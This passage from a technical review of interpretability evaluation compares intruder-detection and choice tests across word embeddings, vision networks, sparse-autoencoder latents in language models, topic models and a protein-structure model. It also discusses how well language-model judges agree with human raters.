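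Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, report the same figures for SPINE and SINr-2, so the two papers describe one human experiment. The later paper compares SINr's 62% with the 26% that word2vec scored in the original SPINE study. This comparison overstates SINr's advantage, because the 62% includes hesitations and cases where raters thought every word belonged. The forced-choice estimate of 52% allows a fairer comparison, though the vocabularies and chance levels still differ.

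The later paper doubts that anyone will evaluate dimensions systematically until better automatic methods exist. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) uses one that keeps the intruder but needs no raters. For each dimension $a$ of a vector with $d$ dimensions, a program compares two distances:

$$\text{DistRatio} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{a=1}^{d}\frac{\text{InterDist}(a)}{\text{IntraDist}(a)}$$

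$\text{IntraDist}(a)$ is the average distance between the top words, and $\text{InterDist}(a)$ is the average distance from the top words to the intruder. If the top words are 0.5 apart on average and the intruder is 0.75 away from them, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio near 1 means the intruder is about as far from the top words as they are from each other.

This formula measures separation, but it relies on distance between vectors matching what people notice. Averaging the scores across dimensions can also mislead, because one high score can outweigh several dimensions on which the intruder doesn't stand out at all. For example, a dimension whose top words are near-duplicates, with an average distance of 0.1, would score 8 if the intruder were 0.8 away.

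### Choosing between two images

Researchers studying vision networks developed a different test. A convolutional network passes small filters over an image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, that shows where in the image the filter responds. Borowski and colleagues treated each feature map as a unit and used the average over its grid as the unit's activation.

To understand such a unit, researchers often use feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to increase the unit's activation. It was unclear whether the resulting synthetic images helped anyone understand the network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this by asking people to predict what a unit would do.

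In the main version, a participant sees nine reference images on one side of the screen that activate the unit strongly, and nine on the other side that activate it very weakly. Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the middle. One activates the unit strongly and the other weakly, and the participant has to pick which is which, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

The first experiment had ten participants and 45 units from GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories. With synthetic reference images, participants were right 82% of the time. With ordinary photographs as references, they were right 92% of the time and answered 3.7 seconds faster. Without any references, they were close to chance. This control shows that participants relied on the references and not on something obvious in the query images.

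A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, gave similar results. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, whereas raters who know the vocabulary have an advantage on specialised topics. The number of reference images mattered more than expertise. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, it was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images.

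Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could, to find out how much the images could help at best. They ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly each activated the unit, then took the strong query image from the top 110 and the weak one from the bottom 20. Even so, the researchers were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly, and couldn't explain how. People can evidently predict a unit's response without relying on a theme that others could easily name.

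### Larger networks and weaker activations

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to compare nine networks. They had two reasons to think scale might improve interpretability. A larger network has more units, so each unit might have to represent fewer features. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people use.

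The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For each network, at least 63 Mechanical Turk workers judged 84 randomly chosen units, with 30 workers judging each unit.

With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every network. Neither more parameters nor more training data made units easier to interpret, and the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer designs did worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network tested with both. However, the test covered only single units, so it would miss any improvement if larger networks represent meanings as directions that run across many units.

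For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task harder by keeping the reference images but choosing less extreme query images. Even with queries around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

This could have been unfair if a unit responded to one kind of image at the very top of its range and to another kind slightly lower down. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single peak with a smooth tail, and concluded that units probably behave similarly on the easier and harder images. But a smooth distribution doesn't prove that the images have the same content. A unit could respond most strongly to dogs and gradually less strongly to a mixture of dogs, wolves and fur coats without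 producing a second peak. In either case, the reference images didn't show people most of the unit's range.

Units that were easy in the original task didn't always stay easy in the harder ones. Some of this is noise, since a unit with 30 answers and a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points in its score. But the overall fall in accuracy is far too large for noise to explain.

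### Replacing the participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore released their data, with more than 130,000 answers, so that others could develop automatic measures and compare them with human results. About 76,000 of these answers passed all the quality checks.

They tried two simple predictors themselves, expecting units to be easier if they responded to few images or if their activation was concentrated in one part of the image. Neither property was reliably related to people's accuracy. Predicting which units people will understand evidently requires some measure of what the images look like.

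In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the task with a program that judges how similar images look. For each query image, such a program can subtract the average similarity to the weak references from the average similarity to the strong ones, and choose the query with the higher result. It can test every unit in a network, which would be far too expensive with people.

The substitution works only to the extent that the program detects the same similarities people do. Two photographs may look very different overall but share a small curved edge that activates the unit, and a person might spot it when a program doesn't. Zimmermann and colleagues hoped that automatic measures would eventually let researchers train networks to be more interpretable. Such training could make the measure less reliable, because a network could learn to score well without becoming any clearer to people,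 so researchers would need to repeat the human test on the trained network.

### How the designs differ

| | Intrusion test on a word-vector dimension | Choice test on a vision unit |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Usually five words | Two images |
| Chance level | 20% | 50% |
| Examples of the group | Four, mixed with the intruder | Up to nine, labelled as strong |
| Examples from outside the group | Only the hidden intruder | Up to nine, labelled as weak |
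| Rater's task | Find the word that doesn't belong | Predict which new image activates the unit |
| Can it test weaker activation? | Not in the usual version | Yes, with less extreme query images |

An accuracy of 80% with two images is a weaker result than 75% with five words because the chance levels differ. Corrected for chance, the scores are 0.60 and 0.69. Choice tests also need more responses for the same precision. If people know the answer 60% of the time and otherwise guess, estimating that 60% takes nearly twice as many responses with two options as with five.

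The arrangement of the examples probably matters more. In an intrusion test, the rater has to work out the theme from a list that includes an unidentified misleading word, whereas the references in a choice test are already sorted. Templeton's hints fall between these designs, because they give the rater reliable information about the group but leave the list mixed. A low intrusion score can therefore mean that people missed a theme they could have used if they had seen examples of it without an intruder.

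A choice test doesn't require a unit to have a single theme. If a unit responds to both animal faces and cars, the strong references would probably include some of each, and a participant who saw a car among the query images could match it to the cars. This polysemantic unit would therefore score well. An intrusion test can also miss such a mixture, but someone reading its short list at least has a chance to notice it.

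The two tests also cover different parts of a unit's range. The usual intrusion test shows only the top four words of a dimension, so it doesn't test the word ranked 500th. On the vision networks, people's understanding broke down well within the top few per cent of activations. Word vectors may not behave the same way, but an experimenter could check by taking the four words from further down the ranking and keeping the intruder in the bottom half. The version of the test for language-model features similarly uses passages of text sampled at different activation strengths.

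## Intruder detection for features of language models

Readers can judge a word-vector dimension from a handful of words. Latents in a language model are harder to judge because they respond to words in context, and one sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000 of them. Researchers therefore usually have one language model describe each feature in a sentence and another test the description. Intruder detection tests the feature directly, without a description.

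### Scoring a description

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) introduced explanation-based scoring and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what they had in common. It then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token (a word or part of a word). The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. More than 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

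Simulation is expensive because it requires a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed cheaper tests that check only whether the description separates activating text from other text. In detection, a model uses the description to predict which of several passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the latent. Using the open model Llama 3.1 70B and 100 passages per latent, they estimated that scoring 100,000 latents would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

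A 2024 blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that developed these cheaper tests, gives the example of a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the description is just "the word stop", the scoring model will wrongly predict that the latent activates on "the bus stop". If it is "stop after don't", the model will fail to predict that the latent activates on "won't stop". The latent gets a lower score in both cases, even though its behaviour is simple.

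### When the description is at fault

A low score can reflect a poor description rather than a poor feature. OpenAI found that average scores for the same neurons rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and also when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its first description.

The quality of a description also depends on which passages the describing model reads. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest activations were often too narrow to cover weaker ones, while descriptions based on the whole range were sometimes too broad to be informative.

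van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly and changed one step of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. When they drew new activating passages at random, reliability was about 0 for simulation, at most 0.18 for detection and at most 0.35 for fuzzing. With simulation and detection, the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. Changing the model that wrote the descriptions did less damage to detection, which kept a reliability of 0.75 to 0.85, but fuzzing fell to 0.30 or lower.

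These figures may be worse than usual. The passages came from samples of 320,000 tokens, compared with 10 million in the study by Paulo and colleagues, so rare latents probably had few activating passages. Still, a researcher who scores each latent once with a small sample could easily misidentify the most interpretable ones.

A more basic objection is that a feature might be interpretable even if nobody can describe it briefly. OpenAI acknowledged that a neuron could represent a concept that people have no words for. A description of such a neuron would score badly no matter how good the model that wrote it was.

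Before intruder detection, researchers mainly asked people to rate features directly. For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated the interpretability of a small language model's features from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random SAE latents 52.8. The 30 latents that mattered most for a task involving people's professions averaged 81.5. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues asked raters whether each latent was interpretable (yes, maybe or no) without telling them which kind of SAE it came from. The results did not establish that gated SAEs had more interpretable latents than standard ones.

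Raters in both studies also had to write a description, so a latent that was easy to recognise but hard to describe could get a low rating.

### A test without descriptions

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, suggested using intrusion tests to judge the features that SAEs and similar methods extract, since nobody has a list of a network's true features to compare them with. They assume that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture of several. For example, a unit that responds to elephants is easier to understand than one that responds to elephants and balls. If this assumption holds, a method that separates the features correctly should score higher on an interpretability test than one that leaves them mixed. But a network could also have true features that make no sense to people, and extracting these would lower a method's score.

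They also point out that the odd one out depends on the theme. In "apple, orange, android", the intruder is "android" if the theme is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. Adding "pear" and "plum" would make it clear that the theme is fruit, so it is a good idea to show several genuine examples.

Paulo and Belrose (2026) turned the suggestion into an experiment in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, and they credit a discussion with Klindt for starting the project. They call a latent interpretable if a person can distinguish examples that activate it from examples that don't, without having to explain the difference. The definition in the paper's 2025 version also required an intuitive understanding of the latent's meaning. The newer definition is easier to test because it requires only what the raters do in the experiment.

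### Building a trial

For each latent, Paulo and Belrose sort the activating passages by activation strength and divide them into ten equal groups, or deciles. They choose a decile at random, draw four passages from it, and add an intruder, a passage that activates other latents but not this one. The rater, a person or a language model, sees the five 32-token passages as a numbered list and has to pick the intruder.

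Highlights mark the tokens that activate the latent. An intruder without highlights would be obvious, so randomly chosen tokens in it are highlighted too. The number of tokens chosen is the average number highlighted in the other four passages, rounded down.

Single words wouldn't work for many latents. The top tokens of the "stop" latent would just be "stop" four times, without the "don't" or "won't" that matters. Paulo and Belrose also found that many latents activate on more than one token in a passage, sometimes on several in a row.

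Their paper uses a latent for units of measurement as an illustration. An invented trial for such a latent might look like this, with shorter passages and the highlights in bold:

1. The barge carried 2000 **kg** of steel
2. Farmers brought in 10 **tons** of wheat
3. The dog was walking **in** the park
4. She added 2 **g** of sand
5. They waited 40 **min** for the bus

Most people would pick the third passage without having to decide whether the theme is units of measurement or words that follow a number. A model that writes a description has to choose one. If it chose "words that follow a number", the description would wrongly cover "a house with 10 rooms", and the latent would get a lower score.

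The same phrase would make a difficult intruder if "rooms" were highlighted, but a random draw will rarely produce an intruder that close. The requirement that the intruder activate other latents excludes very little, because the SAEs in the main experiment kept the 32 largest activations for every token, so almost any passage activates many latents. Most intruders are therefore probably about as distant from the other examples as "jealousy" is from a list of trees.

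### How often people found the intruder

Paulo and Belrose tested SAEs from four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They served as the human raters and found the intruder 64% of the time on 105 latents, or 0.55 after correcting for the 20% chance of guessing right. On the highest deciles, their accuracy was 78%, or 0.73 after correction. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

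The 2025 version reports 65% accuracy on 56 latents. The other three results (78%, a third and one in seven) are the same in both versions, so they may describe the smaller sample.

The accuracy for a single latent is approximate, because people usually answered only 10 to 20 questions about each. With 15 questions and a true accuracy of 64%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points. If people could only guess, a latent would still score above 30% about one time in six.

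People with less experience might do worse than Paulo and Belrose, who had designed the test and knew what SAE latents tend to look like. The two could also have learned a latent's theme from earlier questions about it, whereas a language model starts every trial afresh. They mixed questions about different latents to reduce this advantage, but some of it may have remained.

Some low-scoring latents may also have a clear effect on what the model writes. EleutherAI describes a latent that makes the model more likely to produce "she" and "her", although it activates on function words and punctuation marks that seem to have nothing in common. Intruder detection would miss this effect, as would any description based only on the activating text.

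As with mixed topics, a high score doesn't show that a latent has only one meaning. Suppose a latent responds equally often to units of measurement and to French surnames. In half of the trials, three of the four genuine passages will share a theme and the fourth will have the other theme. The rater sees two odd passages and has to guess between them. In the remaining trials, the four genuine passages are all alike or split two and two, so the intruder is the only passage that doesn't match another. A careful rater would be right 75% of the time, which is higher than the average in the experiment. This polysemantic latent would be interpretable by Paulo and Belrose's definition, because people can tell what activates it.

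### Agreement between people, judges and other scores

Paulo and Belrose regard human evaluation as the gold standard and accept an LLM judge only if its scores correlate strongly with people's. The table gives the correlation of each score with people's accuracy at intruder detection. All the 2025 figures come from 56 latents, except the comparison between two people, which used 40 in both versions.

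| Score compared with people's | Part of the paper | 2025 version | 2026 version | Latents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (rank correlation) | Main text | 0.85 | 0.83 | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Table of judges | 0.84 | 0.83 | 56 or 105 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | Table of judges | 0.83 | 0.80 | 56 or 105 |
| QwQ 32B | Table of judges | 0.78 | 0.78 | 56 or 105 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Table of judges | 0.77 | 0.76 | 56 or 105 |
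| Llama 3.1 8B | Table of judges | 0.64 | 0.52 | 56 or 105 |
| Unnamed LLM judge | Table of methods | 0.84 | 0.75 | 105 |
| Example embedding scoring | Table of methods | 0.48 | 0.78 | 105 |
| Fuzzing | Table of methods | 0.69 | 0.77 | 105 |
| Detection | Table of methods | 0.50 | 0.48 | 105 |
| A second person | Main text | 0.87 | 0.87 | 40 |

The sample for the 2026 table of judges is unclear because its caption gives 56 latents and the main text gives 105. The larger number is more likely, since most of the figures changed between versions. The table also contains errors, so small differences between the judges mean little. Its two halves should mirror each other, but the correlation between Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ is 0.89 in one half and 0.80 in the other.

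In the table of methods, the correlation between people and the LLM judge fell from 0.84 to 0.75, probably because the judge changed. The earlier figure matches the correlation for Claude, and the later one is close to the correlation for Llama 3.1 70B.

In the 2025 version, an LLM judge doing intruder detection agreed with people much more closely than fuzzing did (0.84 versus 0.69). In the 2026 table, fuzzing did slightly better (0.77 versus 0.75), even though it depends on a description. A researcher who only wants to rank latents from these SAEs could apparently use either method with a judge like Llama. Intruder detection is still preferable for judging a latent that is hard to describe.

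The fuzzing result also casts doubt on how widely van der Ben and colleagues' reliability figures apply. If a score has a reliability of 0.35, its expected correlation with any other measure is at most the square root of 0.35, or about 0.59. Fuzzing reached a correlation of 0.77 here, so it must have been more reliable than in their study. One likely reason is that Paulo and Belrose used 100 prompts per latent. Intruder detection also needs many trials, because each one shows only four of a latent's activating passages.

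The two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87 across the 40 latents, although each person answered only three to five questions per latent. With four questions and a true accuracy of 64%, each score has a standard error of 24 percentage points, which would normally keep the correlation much lower. The correlation was possibly this high because both people answered the same questions, so an easy or difficult intruder affected both scores alike. Claude's correlations with the two raters were 0.86 and 0.69, but with 40 latents this difference could be due to chance.

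People mostly scored latents higher than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose see this as a welcome sign that Claude, as the judge, isn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. The result is reassuring on average, but Claude could still be relying on such patterns for some latents.

Paulo and colleagues had earlier compared explanation-based scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The rank correlations were 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Claude's 0.83 is higher, but Paulo and Belrose acknowledge that the results aren't directly comparable. In their study, people and the judge did the same task, whereas in the earlier one people rated how well a description fitted a passage.

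They also tried the automatic methods on other models. The correlation between the LLM judge's intruder scores and fuzzing scores was 0.83 for 50 latents from Gemma 2 9B and 0.70 for 230 latents from the much smaller Pythia-160M. These tests had no human raters, so the evidence of agreement with people comes entirely from one very small language model.

### Strong and weak activations

Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the highest activation decile than in the lowest. Even in the lowest, raters found the intruder more often than chance, and for the most interpretable latents accuracy stayed above 75% in every decile. Weak activations therefore carry some meaningful signal, at least for these latents.

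High intruder detection scores in every decile don't show that a latent means the same thing at every strength. All four genuine passages in a test come from the same decile, so the rater compares weak passages only with each other. A latent that responds strongly to units of measurement and weakly to French surnames could therefore score well in every decile. In the choice tests on vision networks, by contrast, people used strongly activating references to judge weaker images.

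Paulo and Belrose designed a variant to investigate this. All five passages activate the same latent, but four come from one decile and the intruder comes from another. They considered two simple possibilities:

- If a latent stands for a single thing that is either present or absent, passages from different deciles should look much the same, and accuracy should be close to 20%.
- If a latent stands for a matter of degree, neighbouring deciles should be hard to tell apart and distant ones easier. For example, a latent for heat might respond strongly to "scorching" and weakly to "warm". It should then be about as easy to find "warm" among four words like "scorching" as the other way round.

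Llama 3.1 70B judged 3,700 latents, and the results fit neither pattern. Accuracy was 51% when the four passages came from the highest activation decile and the intruder from the lowest. It fell to about 13%, below chance, when the four passages activated the latent weakly and the intruder activated it strongly.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't be both all-or-nothing and limited to one meaning. This is probably right, but an average of 51% only just supports "most". Llama would average 51% if it always found the intruder for 39% of latents and guessed on the rest. It is unlikely to be that accurate, since even people found ordinary intruders only 78% of the time in the highest deciles. If Llama matched that 78% on the latents that change with strength and guessed on the others, about 53% of latents would have to change with strength to produce the 51% average.

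The paper doesn't explain why Llama chose the wrong passages when accuracy fell to 13%. One possibility is that strong activations share a clear theme and weak ones fit it more loosely. Weak passages for the units latent might contain "size 10 shoes", "a dozen eggs", "tons of fun" and "half the class". If the intruder is a strong passage containing "2000 kg of steel", a judge could decide that the theme is quantities, which the steel fits best, and pick "half the class" as the intruder. "Half the class" would be easy to find if it were the intruder among four exact measurements.

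If this is what happens, the results don't rule out graded latents. A latent could reliably track the degree of something when it is strongly present but respond to a lot of unrelated text when it is weak. Paulo and Belrose think some purely graded latents probably exist, but they see no clear evidence of them in these averages. It would be more informative to look at individual latents in both directions, and to give the task to people, since only Llama has done it.

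### Example embedding scoring

Even without descriptions, intruder detection needs a capable language model as the judge. Paulo and Belrose therefore tried a cheaper method that uses an embedding model, a smaller network that turns a passage into a vector so that similar passages get similar vectors. It works much like the choice test for vision units. A program takes a set of activating passages $E^+$ and a set of non-activating ones $E^-$, along with a new passage of each kind, $q^+$ and $q^-$. It then calculates how much more each new passage resembles its own set than the other:

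$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{e \in E^+} \cos(q^+, e) - \sum_{e \in E^-} \cos(q^+, e)\right)$$

$$\Delta_- = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{e \in E^-} \cos(q^-, e) - \sum_{e \in E^+} \cos(q^-, e)\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of passages in each set, and the cosine is higher when two passages are more alike. If $q^+$ has an average cosine of 0.6 with the activating passages and 0.4 with the others, $\Delta_+$ is 0.2. A negative value means the new passage looks more like the wrong set.

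The program repeats this with many sets and combines the results into an AUROC score, the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage leans more towards the activating set than a randomly chosen non-activating passage does. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The first version, from 2025, used a ready-made embedding model with 22 million parameters, and its scores correlated at only 0.48 with people's intruder scores. Paulo and Belrose suspected that the model didn't process the highlights properly and so gave too little weight to the tokens that mattered. For the 2026 version, they fine-tuned a larger model, with 400 million parameters, on passages from about 300 latents of another language model. In a comparison on 112 latents, this raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.78.

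The improved method still depends partly on descriptions. Paulo and Belrose trained the embedding model on 300 latents that all scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. The model therefore learned from latents that were easy to describe, and its scores correlate more strongly with fuzzing scores (0.87) than with people's intruder scores. It may do less well on latents that are hard to describe, which were one reason for avoiding descriptions.

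### Reading only the highlighted words

In the trial about units of measurement, a rater could ignore everything except "kg", "tons", "in", "g" and "min". That is adequate for a latent that activates on certain words wherever they occur, and EleutherAI found many such latents in the early layers of GPT-2. It is inadequate for the "stop" latent, because a rater who sees "stop" highlighted four times and "of" once will find the intruder without noticing "don't" or "won't".

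Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of this shortcut in a different kind of network. Boltz-1 predicts the structure of proteins, which are chains of amino acids, so the raters' passages are short stretches of a chain. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did 40 trials on each of 141 latents and was right 34.3% of the time. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right 36.3% of the time. Claude was right at least half the time on 17 latents, and the rule was too on 16 of those.

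The instructions had told Claude to begin with the identity of the amino acids, which probably encouraged the shortcut. Even so, a high score on this test gave little evidence that the judge had recognised anything about the surrounding protein. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing intruders with the same highlighted amino acid as the genuine examples.

The same precaution would work for text. An intruder for the "stop" latent could be a passage about a bus stop with "stop" highlighted, so that only the context distinguishes it. Researchers could look for such passages among those that activate similar latents, a method EleutherAI has tried for testing descriptions. Paulo and Belrose used random intruders and didn't test a simple rule like the one for proteins, so it is unclear how much of the 64% accuracy on SmolLM2 people could have achieved from the highlighted words alone.

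## Language models as raters

A language model can take an intrusion test under almost the same rules as a person, for far less money. In *ProxAnn* (2025), a study of how to evaluate topic models, people judged only eight of each model's fifty topics because judging them all would have cost too much. The surveys by Hoyle and colleagues cost about 17 cents per usable answer. In their study of a protein model, Jedryszek and Crook paid $28.76 for 5,640 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, or about half a cent each.

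Language models cost less than human raters, so researchers can run many more trials. In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 answer 25 intrusion trials per topic. A complete run, with eight topic models and eight collections of text, comes to roughly 130,000 trials.

A group of 25 people probably includes someone who knows an unusual word and someone who reads a list in an unexpected way. One language model answering 25 times uses the same knowledge and habits each time, so extra trials reduce the effect of chance but not of a shared bias. Researchers often set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to zero. The model then gives nearly the same answer to the same question, so a new trial is informative only if the words or the intruder change.

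If each trial is a separate request, a language model can't learn a topic's theme from earlier trials, as a person might. But its ratings could also be less consistent, because it doesn't have the sense of what a good topic looks like that a person gets from rating twenty of them. It has only the instructions and any examples they include.

Language models are also trained on specialised text that most raters haven't read. Many people can't judge a topic that includes "basidia" and "hyphae", but a large language model's training data probably included a lot about fungi. The model may be a good substitute for a mycologist, but its scores could overstate how coherent a specialised topic would seem to ordinary readers.

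### Rating topics and finding intruders

Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT the same two tasks that Hoyle and colleagues had given people. They used 300 topics from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia, each with 15 human ratings and 26 human intrusion answers. The prompts followed the instructions given to people and described the collection the topics came from. To imitate the variation among human raters, the researchers shuffled the words and set the temperature to 1.

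The table shows rank correlations with people's scores for individual topics, with both collections combined. FLAN-T5 XL is a smaller open model. The last column shows how well people agreed with each other.

| Task | NPMI | C_V | ChatGPT | FLAN-T5 XL | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Rating | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

ChatGPT matched people much better on rating than on intrusion. Its ratings were clearly closer to people's than either co-occurrence score, NPMI or C_V, was, even using the best result that Hoyle and colleagues had found for each score. On intrusion, ChatGPT did slightly worse than both scores. Two open models, Alpaca-7B and Falcon-7B, mostly failed at both tasks.

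ChatGPT found intruders about as accurately as people did (72.2% compared with 71.2%), but it succeeded on different topics. Suppose people find the intruder in the first seven of ten topics and a language model finds it in the last seven. Both are right 70% of the time, but they agree on only four topics.

The study design may explain part of the gap between the tasks. For ratings, ChatGPT and the human raters saw the same ten words. For intrusion, Stammbach and colleagues drew five of the ten words and an intruder at random, as Hoyle and colleagues had done. If these were new draws, ChatGPT often had an easier or harder intruder than people did for the same topic, which would lower the correlation even if it reasoned exactly as they did. Giving both the same six words would test this.

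Newer, more capable language models won't necessarily produce intrusion scores closer to people's. A model that recognised every obscure connection could find nearly all the intruders. It would then score close to 1 on almost every topic, including those that people find confusing, so its scores would be of little use for identifying which topics people understand.

*Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics* uses an intrusion test without a planted intruder. The test gives ChatGPT a topic's top words and has it name the topic in one word and list every word that doesn't fit. The score is the share of words it keeps. All the requests in the study cost less than a dollar, but there is no right answer to check ChatGPT against. For LDA with 20 topics from newsgroup messages, the score was 0.225, so ChatGPT rejected more than three-quarters of the words. The topics may have been poor, but ChatGPT's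 names for them may also have been too narrow. A planted intruder would help distinguish these explanations, because a rater who rejects almost everything can't reliably pick it out.

Researchers who introduce new topic models now use language models for both standard tasks. In *S2WTM* (2025), for example, GPT-4 rated topics and did three series of intrusion tests on each model's 20 topics, giving 60 intrusion answers per model. If the true accuracy is 80% and the answers are independent, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for one model and 7 for the difference between two. Small differences are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. More trials would have reduced the error at little expense.

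### Comparing keywords for a document

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Reading Tea Leaves*, used a language model without asking it to rate topics or find intruders. Their method tests whether a topic model describes individual documents well. Llama 3 8B reads a document and suggests five keywords. The topic model produces its own list for the same document by calculating

$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_k \theta_{d,k}\,\beta_{k,w}$$

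where $\theta_{d,k}$ is topic $k$'s share of document $d$ and $\beta_{k,w}$ is the probability of word $w$ in that topic. A program takes the ten words with the highest values and compares them with Llama's keywords.

The simplest score divides the number of shared words by the combined length of the two lists. For a message about a magneto-optical disc, Llama suggested "formatting", "magneto-optical", "driver", "disc" and "incompatible". The neural topic model NVDM listed "driver" and "disc" among its ten words, for a score of 2/15, or 0.13. LDA scored zero because it listed "disk" instead of "disc". Another version avoids this problem by also counting pairs of words that share a meaning in WordNet.

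Yang and colleagues checked the method on documents for which people had already chosen keywords. They scored LDA once with Llama's keywords and once with people's, and the correlations between the two sets of scores were moderate, ranging from 0.50 to 0.68. Some of this correlation may have little to do with how closely Llama's keywords resemble people's, because both scores use the same words from LDA. If LDA produces only vague words for a document, it will tend to score badly whoever chose the keywords. Llama did neither the rating task nor the intrusion task, so the study can't show on which of them a language model matches people better.

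### Topics made from SAE features

Zheng and colleagues adapted three topic models to use SAE latents instead of words. Their program counts how often each latent is strongly active in a document, and the topic model treats these counts much like word counts. A topic's top items are then short descriptions of latents, usually written by a language model, such as "themes of longing and escape".

GPT-4.1 rated each topic's top ten items from 1 to 3 and took intrusion tests, each with five items and one intruder. The table compares ordinary LDA with the version that uses latents. Each cell gives the average rating, then the intrusion accuracy.

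| Collection | LDA with words | LDA with latents |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup messages | 2.65 / 0.75 | 2.63 / 0.83 |
| Summaries of US bills | 2.96 / 0.71 | 2.88 / 0.81 |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.83 / 0.77 | 2.77 / 0.85 |
| News articles | 2.83 / 0.75 | 2.71 / 0.80 |
| Business reviews | 2.35 / 0.61 | 2.77 / 0.78 |
| Reddit comments | 2.20 / 0.56 | 2.77 / 0.80 |
| Poems | 2.30 / 0.55 | 2.61 / 0.73 |
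| Creative writing | 2.63 / 0.79 | 2.78 / 0.80 |

The version with latents had higher intrusion accuracy on all eight collections, but ordinary LDA had higher ratings on the first four. Which model looked better could therefore depend on the task a researcher chose. The study didn't compare GPT-4.1's ratings or intrusion answers with people's, so it doesn't show which task GPT-4.1 does more like a person.

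Human raters did check GPT-4.1's judgments on a third task, in which it chose which of two models' topics better described a document. Sixty-eight people did a similar task on Wikipedia articles and poems, and the rank correlations between their scores for the eight models and GPT-4.1's ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. This supports using GPT-4.1 to compare descriptions of documents, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 finds intruders as people do, since that is a different skill.

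Latents may also do better on intrusion tests because their items are multi-word descriptions, which give a rater more information than single words do. "Specific types of flowering plants and their characteristics" would stand out among descriptions of legal terms, while the word "plant" could also mean a factory.

GPT-4.1 had also cleaned up the lists before it tested them. For every model, it could remove up to two of a topic's top twelve items if they seemed not to belong. This is fairer than cleaning up only some models' lists, but the scores no longer measure the topics as the models produced them. For example, removing "taxis" from a topic about politics would hide the kind of mistake that people noticed in the 2009 study.

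### The Boltz-1 study

Jedryszek and Crook's study of the protein-structure model Boltz-1 shows in more detail what a judge may be responding to. The researchers used an SAE with 2,048 latents, trained on activations from layer 20 of the model's 48-layer trunk. They sampled 150 latents that are active fairly rarely, and 141 of these passed a screening for suitable activations.

The trials largely followed Paulo and Belrose's design, but used 33-residue stretches of protein, with marked residues instead of highlighted tokens. Each genuine stretch was centred on a place where the latent was active, and the intruder on a place where a different latent was active. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also saw each protein's name and up to five notes about nearby residues from the Swiss-Prot database. It completed 24 to 54 trials per latent.

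Claude's overall accuracy was 34.3%, which is only 0.18 after correction for guessing. The number of latents that count as interpretable depends heavily on the threshold. The researchers required Claude to be right at least half the time, and 17 of the 141 latents met that standard. If they had required only that accuracy be significantly above chance, 61 would have passed.

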